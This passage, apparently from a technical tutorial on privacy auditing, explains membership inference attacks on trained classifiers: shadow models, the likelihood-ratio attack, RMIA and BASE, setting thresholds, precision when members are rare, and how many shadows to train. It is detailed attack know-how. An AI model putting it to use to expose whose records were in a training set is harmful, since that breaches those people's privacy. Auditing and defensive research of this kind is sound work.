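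The likely reason is that a fully grown decision tree predicts every record it trained on with complete certainty. An attack classifier trained only on decision trees learns to use that certainty to identify training records. A logistic regression is rarely that certain, even on its training records, so the attack classifier labels nearly everything the same way. An attack classifier trained on logistic regressions learns from smaller differences between training records and other records, so it can easily detect the larger differences in a tree.

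Mismatched shadows won on five of Truex and colleagues' seven data sets, but by at most 0.16 percentage points over a fully matched attack. Each win also came from the best of many combinations, which an attacker without the right answers could not have picked out in advance. A bad mismatch did 17 points worse against logistic regression and 23 points worse against decision trees. The results show only that many kinds of shadow can work against a very leaky model, not that the type of shadow is unimportant.

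In the same experiments on CIFAR-10, attack accuracy had a standard deviation of 6.4 percentage points when the type of hidden model was fixed and the shadows and attack classifiers varied. When the shadow type was fixed and everything else varied, it was 12.3 points. So the type of hidden model affected accuracy more than the attacker's choices did.

### Three wrong guesses at once

These older tests mostly changed one thing at a time, but an outsider is likely to get several things wrong together. *Practical Bayes-Optimal Membership Inference Attacks* (2025) covers such a case for graph neural networks, which classify the items in a network, such as papers linked by citations, partly from their neighbours. The researchers used Cora, a citation network with about 3,000 papers:

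- The hidden model was a graph convolutional network, which blends information from a paper's neighbours with fixed weights. The shadows were graph attention networks, which learn how much weight each neighbour should get.
- The hidden model trained on 35% of the papers, and each shadow on 50%.
- The hidden model used gradient descent with momentum, and the shadows used Adam.

Averaged over ten hidden models, every attack's AUC was at least 10 points lower (on a scale of 100) than when the shadows matched, and the likelihood-ratio attack's was 20 points lower.

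| Attack | Shadows | Matched AUC | Matched true positive rate at 1% false positives | AUC with all three guesses wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Likelihood ratio | 8 | 0.82 | 8.2% | about 0.62 |
| RMIA | 8 | 0.81 | 15.6% | 0.71 or lower |
| BASE, the paper's own attack | 8 | 0.81 | 15.7% | 0.71 or lower |
| BASE with OUT shadows only | 4 | 0.81 | 16.5% | 0.71 or lower |
| Neural network trained on shadow outputs | 8 | 0.69 | 3.1% | 0.59 or lower |

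The likelihood-ratio attack had the highest AUC in the table with matched shadows. When the shadows were mismatched, a neural network trained on shadow outputs did better at low false positive rates, though the likelihood-ratio attack had easily beaten this older style of attack before. The OUT-only version of BASE found the most members at low false positive rates.

BASE in effect divides the hidden model's probability for the right answer by the shadows' average, so it needs only one number from the shadows for each record. The likelihood-ratio attack needs estimates of the typical output of the IN shadows and of the OUT shadows, and of how much each varies. With eight shadows these estimates are already rough, and shadows of the wrong design may distort all of them. That probably explains the difference, though the experiment doesn't isolate the cause.

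It also doesn't show which of the three wrong guesses caused the damage. The image experiments suggest that the optimizer mattered least. The share of the data may have mattered a lot, since it affects how much a model overfits. Anyone with limited time should first match the settings that govern overfitting, such as the amount of data, the augmentation and the length of training, and leave the optimizer for last.

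### Consistency and diversity

Bai and colleagues (2025) found that, besides lacking fresh training subsets, their copied shadows performed worse than hoped because they were not consistent enough with the hidden model and were too similar to one another.

Consistency is the overlap between the shadows' bell curve and the hidden model's. They fitted both curves to logit scores. A logit score is log(p/(1 − p)), where p is the probability given to the right answer, and it spreads out probabilities that crowd together near 1. Their measure of overlap was the Bhattacharyya coefficient, which is 1 for identical curves and close to 0 for curves that barely overlap. For two bell curves with means μ₁ and μ₂ and standard deviations σ₁ and σ₂, the coefficient is

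√(2σ₁σ₂ / (σ₁² + σ₂²)) × exp(−(μ₁ − μ₂)² / (4(σ₁² + σ₂²))).

Suppose the shadows' scores on training records average 8 and the hidden model's average 5, both with a standard deviation of 2. These averages correspond to probabilities of 0.9997 and 0.993, which look almost the same, but the coefficient is only 0.75. If the hidden model's average were 2, a probability of 0.88, the coefficient would be 0.32.

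The copies with low consistency were those with connections missing from their convolutional layers, at a rate of 5% or 8%. An outsider without the hidden model's training records can still compare the two curves on records that the model almost certainly wasn't trained on, such as ones created after its release. A high coefficient is not enough by itself, because two models can have the same overall curve but differ in which pictures are difficult for them, and the strongest attacks rely on the difficulty of each picture.

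Bai and colleagues measured diversity by entropy, which is low when outputs cluster together and high when they spread out. They started with four shadows and measured how much the entropy rose as they added more. Copies with connections missing from their fully connected layers added less entropy than the same number of ordinary shadows. These copies largely provided information the attack already had, so it improved only slightly.

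Encouraging diversity directly also helped. One method for training many shadow models together added two penalties for shadows that resembled one another. On a 100-class image task, this raised the AUC from 0.83 to 0.87 and the share of members found at a 1% false positive rate from 35% to 42%. The penalties were kept small because the gain depended on setting them at a suitable strength.

All these shadows had the hidden model's architecture, so the result doesn't support mixing architectures. The useful diversity came from randomness in the training and in the choice of data, which would also make one hidden model differ from another. A shadow from another family adds diversity too, but some of it is variation that no hidden model of the real design would show. Mixing families is therefore worthwhile only if the outsider doesn't know the hidden model's family.

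Bai and colleagues also found that the OUT-only likelihood-ratio attack worked better with their imperfect shadows than the full version, which uses IN shadows too. They attribute this to the full version's sensitivity to how shadows behave on their own training data. Together with the result on Cora, this suggests that an outsider who is unsure of the hidden model's design should at least try an OUT-only attack, although it is usually a little weaker when the shadows match the hidden model.

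### Testing transfer by holding out a family

Before relying on shadows of a guessed design, an outsider can measure how well shadows predict a model of a design that none of them shares:

1. Choose several families that the hidden model might plausibly belong to. Put close relatives such as ResNet-18 and ResNet-50 in the same family. If one is among the shadows when the other plays the hidden model, the test is too easy.
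2. Train the same number of models in each family, each on a random half of the pool, and keep a record of which half.
3. Set one family aside. Treat each of its models in turn as the hidden model, and attack it with shadows from all the other families.
4. Attack the same models again, this time with shadows from their own family. Use the same number of shadows as in step 3, or the comparison will mix up the effect of the family with the effect of the number.
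5. Compare the AUC and the true positive rate at a low false positive rate. Also set a threshold on the shadows alone, as in a real attack, and count how many non-members it flags.
6. Repeat with each family set aside, and pay most attention to the worst result.

The models in step 2 serve as both shadows and hidden models, so the test only requires training the five families of 64 models, or 320 in total. Carlini and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 classifier in six minutes, and at that rate 320 models would take 32 hours.

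Each family needs more than one hidden model. In the matched tests on Cora, the likelihood-ratio attack found 8.2% of members at a false positive rate of 1%, with a standard deviation of 3.5 points across ten hidden models. A fall to 5% on a single model could therefore easily be chance. Using the same hidden models in steps 3 and 4 removes some of this noise, because a model that happens to be leaky will be leaky in both.

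The matched run distinguishes a failure of transfer from a model that doesn't leak. In Truex and colleagues' table, attacks on naïve Bayes scored about 50% with every kind of shadow, including the matched kind, so there was nothing to transfer. Attacks on logistic regression scored 67.4% with matched shadows but 50.0% with decision trees, which is a failure of transfer. They used one family of shadows at a time, so a pooled set might have done better than its worst member.

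The AUC can also stay high when transfer fails. If the held-out models are generally more confident than the shadows, members may still score higher than non-members, but a threshold set on the shadows will be too low. A threshold meant to flag 1% of non-members might flag 6%, which would mean 600 false accusations among 10,000 non-members instead of 100. This failure is easy to overlook because the AUC and the usual true positive rates rely on thresholds chosen using the true membership labels, which an outsider doesn't have for the real hidden model.

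The fix depends on what went wrong. If one family of shadows misleads the attack, as decision trees did, the outsider can drop it or give it less weight. If the held-out models overfit more or less than the shadows, changing the shadows' augmentation or training length may close the gap. An attack such as BASE or RMIA may degrade less than the likelihood-ratio attack, and some methods avoid some of the guesswork by training the shadows to imitate the hidden model's answers. If none of this works, the outsider can still report a conditional result, such as "probably a member, if the model is a residual network".

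After the test, the held-out family goes back into the pool, so the real attack should do at least as well as the test suggests if the hidden model belongs to any of the families. The test is much weaker evidence about a design unlike all of them. Neither the image tests nor the graph tests above measured transfer between convolutional networks and transformers, the other main kind of image classifier today. An outsider who can't rule out either should train both and hold each out in turn.

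## Turning shadow outputs into a prediction and a threshold

After the shadow models are trained, each record has one output from every shadow model and one from the hidden model. A scoring rule combines these outputs into a single score, and a threshold sets which scores lead the test to flag a record as a member. Most research has gone into the scoring rule, but the threshold determines how many non-members the test flags by mistake.

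### Why one loss threshold fails

The simplest scoring rule needs no shadow models and flags a record as a member if the hidden model's loss on it is low. This rule should be at its best on the records with the lowest loss, but Carlini and colleagues found that only 48% of the 1% of images with the lowest loss on their CIFAR-10 classifier were members, slightly worse than random guessing. All of the 1% with the highest loss were non-members. A high loss is therefore good evidence that a record was not in the training data, but a low loss is almost no evidence that it was.

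A single loss threshold applies the same cutoff to every record, so it also flags non-members that are easy to predict. Carlini and colleagues trained 1,024 models on random subsets of CIFAR-10 and compared each image's losses in the models that trained on it with its losses in the models that did not. Some images had a low loss either way. Others had a high loss in models that had never seen them and a very low one in models that had, and a few kept a fairly high loss even in models that trained on them. *Calibrating One-Round Membership Inference with Neighbors* also argues that a record's loss should be judged relative to what is normal for that record.

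A single threshold is still a reasonable choice for someone who knows nothing about the record. Ye, Maddi and colleagues (2021), in *Enhanced Membership Inference Attacks against Machine Learning Models*, showed that under certain assumptions it comes close to the best possible test for a random record and a random model. A better test needs information about the particular record or model, and shadow models provide information about the record.

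### The likelihood-ratio attack

LiRA, the likelihood-ratio attack of Carlini and colleagues, weighs two explanations of the hidden model's output: that the model trained on the record, and that it did not. For one record, the steps are:

1. Query every IN shadow and every OUT shadow with the record, and note the probability p that each gives to the correct answer.
2. Convert each probability to a logit score, log(p/(1 − p)).
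3. Fit one bell curve (a Gaussian) to the IN scores and another to the OUT scores. This takes four numbers: the means μ_in and μ_out and the standard deviations σ_in and σ_out.
4. Query the hidden model with the record and convert its probability to a logit score, s.
5. Divide the height of the IN curve at s by the height of the OUT curve at s. The result is the likelihood ratio, Λ. The larger it is, the stronger the evidence of membership.

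The Neyman–Pearson lemma, a result from statistics, gives a good reason to use a ratio. When both explanations are fully specified, putting a threshold on the ratio of their likelihoods finds at least as many true positives as any other test with the same false positive rate. Ideally the ratio would cover the whole hidden model, parameters included, but nobody can compute how likely a whole neural network is. LiRA uses only the model's output on the one record and estimates the two curves from a limited number of shadows, so the lemma does not guarantee that LiRA is the best attack.

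Bell curves fit logit scores much better than they fit probabilities or losses, because the logit spreads out the probabilities just below 1, turning 0.99 into 4.6, 0.999 into 6.9 and 0.9999 into 9.2. Assuming a bell curve also reduces the number of shadows needed. Carlini and colleagues made this assumption and matched the results of Ye and colleagues, who did not, using 400 times fewer models. A fitted curve also gives probabilities for scores more extreme than any shadow produced, which a tester with 128 OUT shadows needs to aim for a false positive rate of 0.1%.

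How the logit is computed also matters. When p is very close to 1, rounding can erase 1 − p. Replacing 1 − p with the sum of the probabilities of all the wrong answers is safer, but this requires the model's full list of probabilities. The scoring methods Carlini and colleagues tried all had AUCs between 0.68 and 0.72, but their true positive rates at low false positive rates differed by orders of magnitude.

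The tester can also query altered copies of a picture and fit the curves to several scores at once. On CIFAR-10, querying only the original image found 5.6% of the members at a false positive rate of 0.1%. Adding the mirror image raised this to 7.5%, and using 18 mirrored and shifted versions raised it to 8.4%. Using all 162 possible versions gave no further improvement.

### A worked example

Suppose a record's logit scores have an IN mean of 6 and an OUT mean of 3, both with a standard deviation of 1.5. Shadow models trained on the record typically give the correct answer a probability of about 0.998, compared with about 0.953 for those trained without it. The hidden model gives 0.996, which is a logit score of 5.5.

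That score is 0.33 standard deviations below the IN mean and 1.67 above the OUT mean. A bell curve's height z standard deviations from its centre is proportional to exp(−z²/2), which gives 0.946 for the IN curve and 0.249 for the OUT curve. A model that trained on the record is therefore about 3.8 times as likely to produce this score as one that did not.

When the two standard deviations are equal, the ratio simplifies to

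log Λ = (μ_in − μ_out)/σ² × (s − (μ_in + μ_out)/2).

Here that is 3/2.25 × (5.5 − 4.5) = 1.33, and e^1.33 is again 3.8. The second bracket is the distance between the hidden model's score and the midpoint of the two means. The fraction in front of it gives more weight to records on which training makes a large difference.

An easier record shows why the likelihood ratio works better than a loss threshold. Suppose its IN mean is 7.5, its OUT mean is 7, both standard deviations are 1, and the hidden model's score is 6.5, which corresponds to a probability of 0.998. A loss threshold would rank this record as more likely to be a member than the first one, but its likelihood ratio is 0.69, which is slight evidence against membership.

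The full, "online" version of LiRA needs new IN shadows for any record outside the pool. The offline version uses only OUT shadows, so the tester can train them all in advance. It has no IN curve, so it estimates how often a model that had not trained on the record would score at least as high as the hidden model. For the first record, the chance of a score at least 1.67 standard deviations above the OUT mean is about 0.05. A smaller probability is stronger evidence of membership.

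One in twenty is weak evidence if the aim is a false positive rate of 0.1%. At that rate, the offline test would require a score of about 7.6, which is 3.09 standard deviations above the OUT mean. Only about 14% of the models trained on this record would score that high. A strict test will therefore usually miss even a record on which training has a clear effect.

The training records that the attack identifies tend to be unusual. Carlini and colleagues added unusual images, 1,000 at a time, to CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images. For each image, they divided the gap between the IN and OUT means by the sum of the two standard deviations. (This scaled gap is 1 for the record in the worked example.) It was close to 0 for ordinary CIFAR-10 images, larger for ImageNet images of the same kinds of object, and much larger for deliberately mislabeled CIFAR-10 images.

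The full ratio can also fail where the tail probability does not. Suppose the IN scores average 6 with a standard deviation of 0.5, and the OUT scores average 3 with a standard deviation of 2. If the hidden model scores 9, it is six standard deviations above the IN mean and three above the OUT mean. The ratio is about 0.000005, which looks like very strong evidence against membership, even though only about one OUT model in 740 would score that high. The offline test would treat the same score as strong evidence of membership. This can happen when the hidden model is more confident than its shadows, and it may be one reason why Bai and colleagues got better results from OUT shadows alone when their shadows were imperfect.

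### What each part contributes

Carlini and colleagues compared LiRA with earlier attacks, using 256 shadow models for each attack that needed them. The middle columns show the share of members found at a false positive rate of 0.1%.

| Attack | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Average accuracy on CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One loss threshold | 0.0% | 0.0% | 59.4% |
| Shokri's classifier | 0.3% | 1.6% | 59.6% |
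| Loss minus the OUT shadows' average | 1.3% | 5.4% | 59.1% |
| Loss minus the midpoint of the IN and OUT averages | 1.7% | 7.4% | 56.3% |
| LiRA | 8.4% | 27.6% | 63.8% |

At a low false positive rate, LiRA found 28 times as many CIFAR-10 members as Shokri's classifier, although its average accuracy was only about four points higher. The midpoint rule ranked last by accuracy, but it was the best of the older methods in the table at that false positive rate.

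They then started with the plain loss threshold and added LiRA's components one at a time. Each column below starts from the same attack, and the figures are again the share of CIFAR-10 members found at a false positive rate of 0.1%.

| After adding | No shadows | OUT shadows only | IN and OUT shadows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (one loss threshold) | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| A separate threshold for each record | not possible | 1.3% | 1.7% |
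| Logit scores | 0.1% | 4.7% | 1.9% |
| Bell curves | not possible | 4.7% | 5.6% |
| Extra queries | 0.1% | 7.1% | 8.4% |

Without a separate threshold for each record, the other improvements barely help. With one, the most useful improvement depends on whether the attack uses only OUT shadows or both IN and OUT shadows. Logit scores nearly quadruple the OUT-only result, while bell curves add nothing to it. Bell curves triple the IN-and-OUT result, which logit scores barely change. The simplified formula suggests why. Without bell curves, the IN-and-OUT attack only subtracts the midpoint between the IN and OUT means, so a member typically stands out by half the gap between them. The OUT-only attack subtracts the OUT mean, so a member typically stands out by the whole gap. Bell curves make up for this difference by giving more weight to records with a wide gap.

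In these experiments the offline version was nearly as good as the full one. At a false positive rate of 0.1%, it found at most 20% fewer members with the same number of shadows. Jebreel and colleagues found a much larger difference on a CIFAR-10 classifier trained in a similar way, where the full version found 10.3% of the members and the offline version found 3.3%. It is unclear why the two studies differ so much, but the later one is a reason not to assume that the offline version matches the full one with less computation.

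### Other scoring rules

The two subtraction rules in the comparison are forms of difficulty calibration, which adjusts the hidden model's loss for how hard the record is but doesn't account for how much the shadows' losses vary. Attack R, from Ye and colleagues, accounts for this variation without assuming a shape for the distribution of losses. For a target false positive rate of 5%, it flags a record if the hidden model's loss is as low as the lowest 5% of the OUT shadows' losses on that record. The target rate therefore determines the threshold, but Carlini and colleagues point out that with N shadows the target can't be below 1/N. With 256 shadows, that limit is about 0.4%, too high for a test at 0.1%.

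*Low-Cost High-Power Membership Inference Attacks* (2023) introduced RMIA, which compares the record with others drawn at random from the population. For each record, RMIA divides the hidden model's probability for the correct answer by the shadows' average. The tested record's score is the share of comparisons in which its ratio is at least γ times the other record's. If γ is 1, the score is the record's rank among the others. This is why *Practical Bayes-Optimal Membership Inference Attacks* could prove that RMIA with γ = 1 is equivalent to BASE, which skips the comparison records and makes far fewer queries. On CIFAR-10, RMIA still found many members at low false positive rates with only 250 comparison records. But *Exploring the limits of strong membership inference attacks on large language models* (2025) reports that, on a small language model, RMIA with 10,000 comparison records found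 no members at a false positive rate of 0.01% once γ reached 1.1.

The choice between LiRA and RMIA depends mainly on how many shadows the tester can train. RMIA does better with few shadows, which *Impact of Dataset Properties on Membership Inference Vulnerability of Deep Transfer Learning* (2024) attributes to its not needing an IN curve and an OUT curve for every record. With many shadows, LiRA tends to do better, especially at low false positive rates. Jebreel and colleagues put the crossover at about 128 shadows.

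### Choosing a threshold without the answers

Most studies set the threshold using the true membership labels, which an attacker doesn't have. As Ye and colleagues observe, a real attacker does not sweep through thresholds, and most published attacks include no rule for choosing one in advance.

The likelihood ratio itself doesn't help, because it has no fixed relation to the false positive rate. In the worked example, about one OUT model in 21 would produce a ratio of 3.8 or more, so a threshold of 3.8 gives a false positive rate of about 5%. For a record with the same OUT mean and standard deviations but an IN mean of only 3.5, a model would need a logit score of 9.25 to reach that ratio. Only about one OUT model in 65,000 would get there, so the same threshold gives a false positive rate of about 0.002%.

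The usual solution is to treat some shadows as simulated hidden models, find the threshold that works for each, and use a typical value on the real hidden model. *Practical Bayes-Optimal Membership Inference Attacks* recommends this and reports how much the right threshold varies. For BASE on the Cora citation network, a false positive rate of 1% needed an average threshold of 0.602, with a standard deviation of 0.010 across ten hidden models. For a rate of 0.1%, the average was 0.691 and the standard deviation rose to 0.034. The RMIA paper suggests setting the threshold at 1 minus the intended false positive rate, but in the same test on Cora, RMIA needed a threshold of 0.857 for a rate of 1%, not 0.99.

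Jebreel and colleagues tested the idea at lower false positive rates and on a larger scale. For each of the 256 models of a given type, they found the threshold that gave the intended false positive rate on that model's own non-members. They then attacked each model using the median threshold of the other 255, and counted how many members and non-members that threshold flagged.

### Better-trained models leak less

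Jebreel and colleagues also suspected that earlier studies had attacked models that were too easy. Their standard CIFAR-10 classifier copied the training recipe of Carlini and colleagues. It was 99.9% accurate on its training images, 93.6% accurate on new ones, and had a loss 71 times as high on new images as on training images. They compared it with two better-trained classifiers:

- The regularized classifier had the same design but stronger protection against overfitting. Its training added rotations, colour changes and CutMix, which pastes a patch of one picture into another and mixes their labels. It also switched off 10% of the network at random and doubled the penalty on large parameters.
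- The transfer-learning classifier started from a network already trained on ImageNet. It needed only five passes over the CIFAR-10 images, with still stronger regularization.

The table shows the true positive rate of the full version of LiRA at a false positive rate of 0.1%, with thresholds set on the hidden model itself. The other three data sets are CIFAR-100, a collection of German traffic signs, and the shopping histories that Shokri and colleagues used.

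| Data set | Standard | Regularized | Transfer learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 10.3% | 2.7% | 0.5% |
| CIFAR-100 | 15.8% | 3.1% | 2.4% |
| Traffic signs | 0.27% | not reported | 0.11% |
| Shopping styles | 4.5% | 0.8% | not reported |

Guessing would find 0.1%. The transfer-learning classifier for CIFAR-10 also had a different architecture, but that was not the main cause of the fall, because LiRA found 0.8% with the original architecture pretrained on ImageNet.

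Most of the protection came without any loss of accuracy. On CIFAR-10, accuracy on new images rose from 93.6% to 94.1% with regularization and 97.0% with transfer learning. The exceptions were small drops with regularization alone, about one point on CIFAR-100 and nearly two on the shopping data. Stronger regularization does reduce accuracy. In a separate series on a smaller CIFAR-10 network, the strongest set of image alterations cut the true positive rate from 5.9% to 0.8% but lowered accuracy from 93.8% to 91.3%. A more moderate combination cut the rate to 1.2% with an accuracy of 93.2%.

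Carlini and colleagues had seen the opposite trend, with more accurate CIFAR-10 models leaking more. Their models differed in size as well as in training, and the larger ones leaked more. A bigger network and better regularization can both raise accuracy but probably have opposite effects on privacy, so accuracy alone is a poor guide to how much a model leaks.

The transfer-learning figures cover only the images used in the final stage of training, so they don't measure whether the network leaks the ImageNet pictures it was first trained on.

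### Precision when members are rare

Most of the job applicants whom Bob's test flagged were not in the training data, because members were rare among them. In general, if π is the share of the tested records that are members, T the true positive rate and F the false positive rate, then

precision = πT / (πT + (1 − π)F).

Studies often set π, the share of members among the records tested, at 50%. With π at 1%, there are 99 non-members for every member, so the true positive rate T has to be 99 times the false positive rate F to reach a precision of 50%, and 891 times F to reach 90%.

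The next table gives Jebreel and colleagues' CIFAR-10 results for the full version of LiRA with thresholds from the other models. The figures are averages over the hidden models, with the standard deviation of the false positive rate in brackets.

| Classifier | Intended F | Achieved T | Achieved F | Precision, 1% members | Precision, 10% members |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.1% | 10.2% | 0.101% (0.022) | 51% | 92% |
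| Regularized | 0.1% | 2.8% | 0.189% (0.871) | 22% | 73% |
| Transfer learning | 0.1% | 0.56% | 0.112% (0.056) | 5% | 37% |
| Standard | 0.001% | 3.99% | 0.002% (0.003) | 95% | 99% |
| Regularized | 0.001% | 0.224% | 0.033% (0.466) | 67% | 91% |
| Transfer learning | 0.001% | 0.084% | 0.017% (0.045) | 49% | 71% |

For the standard classifier, thresholds set on shadow models worked almost as well as thresholds set on the hidden model. For the regularized classifier, the average false positive rate was nearly twice the intended rate in one case and 33 times the intended rate in the other. Jebreel and colleagues attribute this to the narrower gap between IN and OUT scores. When the two curves overlap heavily, only extreme scores count as evidence, and their frequency varies between models.

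The lower of the two targets, 0.001%, is also hard to measure. Each model had about 25,000 non-members, and 0.001% of that is a quarter of a record. A threshold set on the hidden model therefore has to exclude every non-member, which is why every classifier had a reported precision of exactly 100% with such a threshold.

### Why the average precision is misleading

At the lower target, the test on the regularized classifier flagged an average of 0.224% of members and 0.033% of non-members. If a test with those rates were applied to a million records, 10,000 of them members, it would flag about 22 members and 327 non-members, a precision of about 6%. But the precision averaged over the same models was 66.5%.

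Both numbers are correct. The 6% is the precision of all the flags pooled together, so models with more flags have more influence on it. Jebreel and colleagues got 66.5% by calculating each model's precision separately and averaging the results, which gives every model equal weight. The two differ so widely because a few models, perhaps only one at this threshold, account for nearly all the false positives.

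The reported standard deviation of the false positive rate was 14 times its mean. Among 256 models it can't be more than 16 times the mean, and it reaches that limit only if one model has all the false positives. If the test flagged about 7.5% of non-members on one model and about 0.004% on each of the other 255, the results would match the reported figures almost exactly. By the same arithmetic on the true positive rate, the test also flagged between 7% and 8% of members on that model, so it did no better there than guessing. The offline version seems to have had an even worse case, flagging about two thirds of both members and non-members on one model.

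The average precision is high because of the other models. If the test flags 0.2% of a model's members and no non-members, its precision on that model is 100%, however rare members are. One false positive among 25,000 non-members is a false positive rate of 0.004%, and it lowers the precision to about a third when 1% of records are members. If half the models have no false positives and half have one, the average precision is about 67%. The bad model's precision is about 1%, but it is only one of the 256 models in the average.

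The 100% scores are too high. A test with a real false positive rate of 0.004% will produce no false positives among 25,000 non-members more than a third of the time. Leaving out the bad model and pooling the flags from the rest gives a precision of roughly a third. This is probably the fairest figure for a typical model, but an outsider with a single hidden model can't be sure that it is typical.

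Using one standard deviation for all records in LiRA, instead of a separate one for each, largely removed the problem. The regularized classifier's false positive rate was then 0.002% (standard deviation 0.003), and its true positive rate rose to 0.636%. If the flags are pooled and 1% of records are members, precision is about 76%, close to the 80% average over models that Jebreel and colleagues report. Carlini and colleagues had recommended the shared standard deviation only for small numbers of shadows, but for well-regularized models it seems better even with 256.

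### Checks on the threshold, and what to report

An outsider can catch the worst failures by counting how many records the test flags. If a test that should flag one non-member in 100,000 flags 7% of all records, the threshold set on the shadow models has not transferred to the hidden model, and none of the test's flags can be trusted.

The outsider can also check the threshold on the hidden model itself, because estimating a false positive rate requires only non-members, such as records created after the model's release. Ye and colleagues' Attack P uses no shadows and sets the loss threshold from the hidden model's losses on population records. The same approach works for a LiRA score. At a false positive rate of 0.1%, though, even 10,000 non-members would yield only about ten false positives, barely enough to estimate the rate. The records must also resemble those under test, or the threshold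 will be wrong.

Another option is to limit the expected proportion of non-members among the records flagged as members. *Membership Inference Attacks with False Discovery Rate Control* (2025) does this by adjusting the estimated probability that each record is a non-member. The tester then doesn't have to guess how rare members are. But the limit may not hold if those estimates come from shadows that are poor stand-ins for the hidden model.

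An auditor who reports LiRA results should therefore give more than one true positive rate:

- Where the threshold came from. One set on the hidden model's own labelled data shows the most that a lucky attacker could achieve, and one set on shadows is closer to what an outsider would achieve. The owner can report both.
- The intended and achieved false positive rates, with the median and the worst case over the simulated hidden models. A mean and standard deviation can hide a single disastrous model.
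- The number of non-members in the test, because it limits how low a false positive rate anyone can measure.
- Precision at several plausible shares of members, both pooled over all flags and averaged over models. Jebreel and colleagues recommend shares of 10% or less.
- The loss on training data and on new data, which indicates how much regularization has already reduced the leak.

Low precision weakens any claim that a particular person's record was in the training data. The privacy risk remains because, as Jebreel and colleagues note, an attacker can use even an unreliable list of flagged records to decide where to look next. If members make up 1% of the population, a precision of 22% means a flagged record is 22 times as likely to be a member as one picked at random.

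## How many shadows to train, and how far the answer depends on chance

Two testers can attack the same hidden model with the same recipe and shadow pool and still flag different records, because each trains a different set of shadows. Training more shadows brings their results closer together but can't remove all the uncertainty, because part of it comes from the hidden model.

### Where the randomness comes from

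Even with fixed settings, chance enters in several places:

- The random subset of the pool that each shadow trains on.
- The initial weights, which are the random parameter values that a network starts from.
- The batch order. Training works through the records in small batches, in random order.
- Random changes during training, such as augmentation and dropout.
- The choice of which shadows to average, if the tester has trained more than the test uses.

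All but the last of these also affected the hidden model, so the same recipe could have produced a noticeably different one.

Controlling the largest source of variation doesn't help much, because the others can produce nearly as much on their own. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training* (2023) compared image classifiers that differed in initial weights, batch order, augmentation or all three, with 4,000 training runs for each comparison. After a single pass over the data, test accuracy had a standard deviation of 1.33 percentage points when all three varied, and 25% to 40% less when only one varied. After full training, any one source produced as much variation as all three together.

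*The FID Lottery* (2026) found a milder version of this in an image generator. Between training runs, the standard deviation of a common image-quality score was 0.438 when everything varied, 0.336 when only the random noise used in training did, 0.294 for initial weights alone and 0.221 for data order alone. If the three sources acted independently, their combined standard deviation would be about 0.50 rather than 0.438, so their effects overlap. Fixing all three still left a standard deviation of 0.047 across 24 retrainings, because processors sharing the work don't always round numbers in the same order.

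These experiments weaken Wang and colleagues' argument that differences between runs come from the data. Their evidence was that fixing the initial weights barely changed how much runs agreed. But if any one source of variation is enough to make two models differ, that would happen even if the weights mattered a great deal. The data still needs special care, as Bai and colleagues' experiments with shared subsets showed. It is safest to give each shadow a fresh subset and a fresh random seed, the number from which a computer generates its random choices.

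### What averaging can remove

The logit scores that different OUT models give a single record have standard deviation s. A tester averages the scores of k OUT shadows to predict the score the hidden model would give that record if it had not trained on it.

The variances of independent quantities add, so the sum of k scores has a variance of ks². Dividing the sum by k divides its variance by k². The average therefore has a variance of s²/k and a spread of s/√k.

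The hidden model, however, is a single draw with its own spread of s. The prediction error is the hidden model's score minus the shadows' average, so its variance is s² + s²/k and its spread is s√(1 + 1/k). With s = 2:

| Shadows averaged (k) | Spread of the average | Spread of the prediction error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.00 | 2.83 |
| 4 | 1.00 | 2.24 |
| 16 | 0.50 | 2.06 |
| 64 | 0.25 | 2.02 |

Training 64 shadows instead of 16 halves the spread of the average but reduces the prediction error by only about 2%. The prediction error never falls below 2, no matter how many shadows you train.

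Confusing the two columns can make weak evidence look overwhelming. Suppose the hidden model scores 3 points above the average of 64 shadows. That is about 1.5 standard deviations of the prediction error, and roughly one OUT model in 15 would score that high by chance. Using the spread of the average instead gives 12 standard deviations, which would seem to prove membership.

The same mistake can happen with a test's overall results. *What Hard Tokens Reveal* (2026) fine-tuned a small language model on clinical notes with three seeds and attacked each version with the same reference model. The attack's AUC was 0.884, 0.828 and 0.827. Resampling the test records had suggested an uncertainty of about 0.002, but that figure covers only the choice of records, not the variation from training the hidden model.

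### How many shadows a test needs

Sixteen shadows would be plenty for a test that needed only the average, which is roughly the case for RMIA and BASE. *A Critical Review on the Effectiveness and Privacy Threats* (2026) notes that RMIA, with only one to four shadows, can do about as well as LiRA, while LiRA with two falls to nearly random guessing.

LiRA needs more shadows because it also estimates how much the scores vary, and a standard deviation is harder to estimate than an average. With n scores from a bell curve, the estimated standard deviation is typically wrong by a fraction of about 1/√(2(n − 1)). The table shows how this error affects an offline test with a target false positive rate of 0.1%, when half of the shadows are OUT for each record.

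| Shadows trained | OUT shadows for the record | Typical error in the standard deviation | False positive rate if the estimate is too low by that much |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 8 | 27% | 1.2% |
| 64 | 32 | 13% | 0.35% |
| 256 | 128 | 6% | 0.19% |

With 16 shadows, ordinary bad luck can make a false alarm on one record 12 times as likely. The tester can allow for this by taking a higher cutoff from Student's t distribution, which has heavier tails than the bell curve. For a false positive rate of 0.1%, the cutoff is 5.1 estimated standard deviations above the mean with 8 OUT shadows, 3.4 with 32 and 3.2 with 128, instead of the bell curve's 3.09. The higher cutoff prevents the extra false alarms, but the test then misses more members.

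In 2021, Carlini and colleagues measured how the number of shadows affects LiRA's true positive rate on CIFAR-10 at a false positive rate of 0.1%. The rate dropped quickly below 64 shadows, and above 64 each additional shadow helped less. Below 64, the attack worked better with a "global" variance, which uses one IN variance and one OUT variance for all records but still estimates the means separately for each record. A global estimate is very precise because it draws on tens of thousands of records, but it treats every record as equally variable. With 1,024 shadows, the global version found slightly fewer members than the version with per-record variances, 7.9% compared with 8.4%. The number 64 is specific to their models. For the well-regularized classifiers in the previous section, a shared variance did better even with 256 shadows.

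Later work replaced this switch between two methods with a gradual mix. *Exponential-Family Membership Inference* (2026) introduces BaVarIA, which pulls each record's variance towards the global value, strongly when there are few shadows and weakly when there are many. In simplified form, if the global value counts for as much as 8 scores, the estimate is

(8 × global variance + n × the record's own variance) / (8 + n).

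The record's own variance gets a third of the weight with 4 OUT shadows and 94% with 128. One version of BaVarIA also uses Student's t distribution in place of the bell curve. Some adjustment for the number of shadows is useful because, in the paper's comparisons of scoring rules, simple variance estimates tended to do best with 8 shadows and complex ones with 254.

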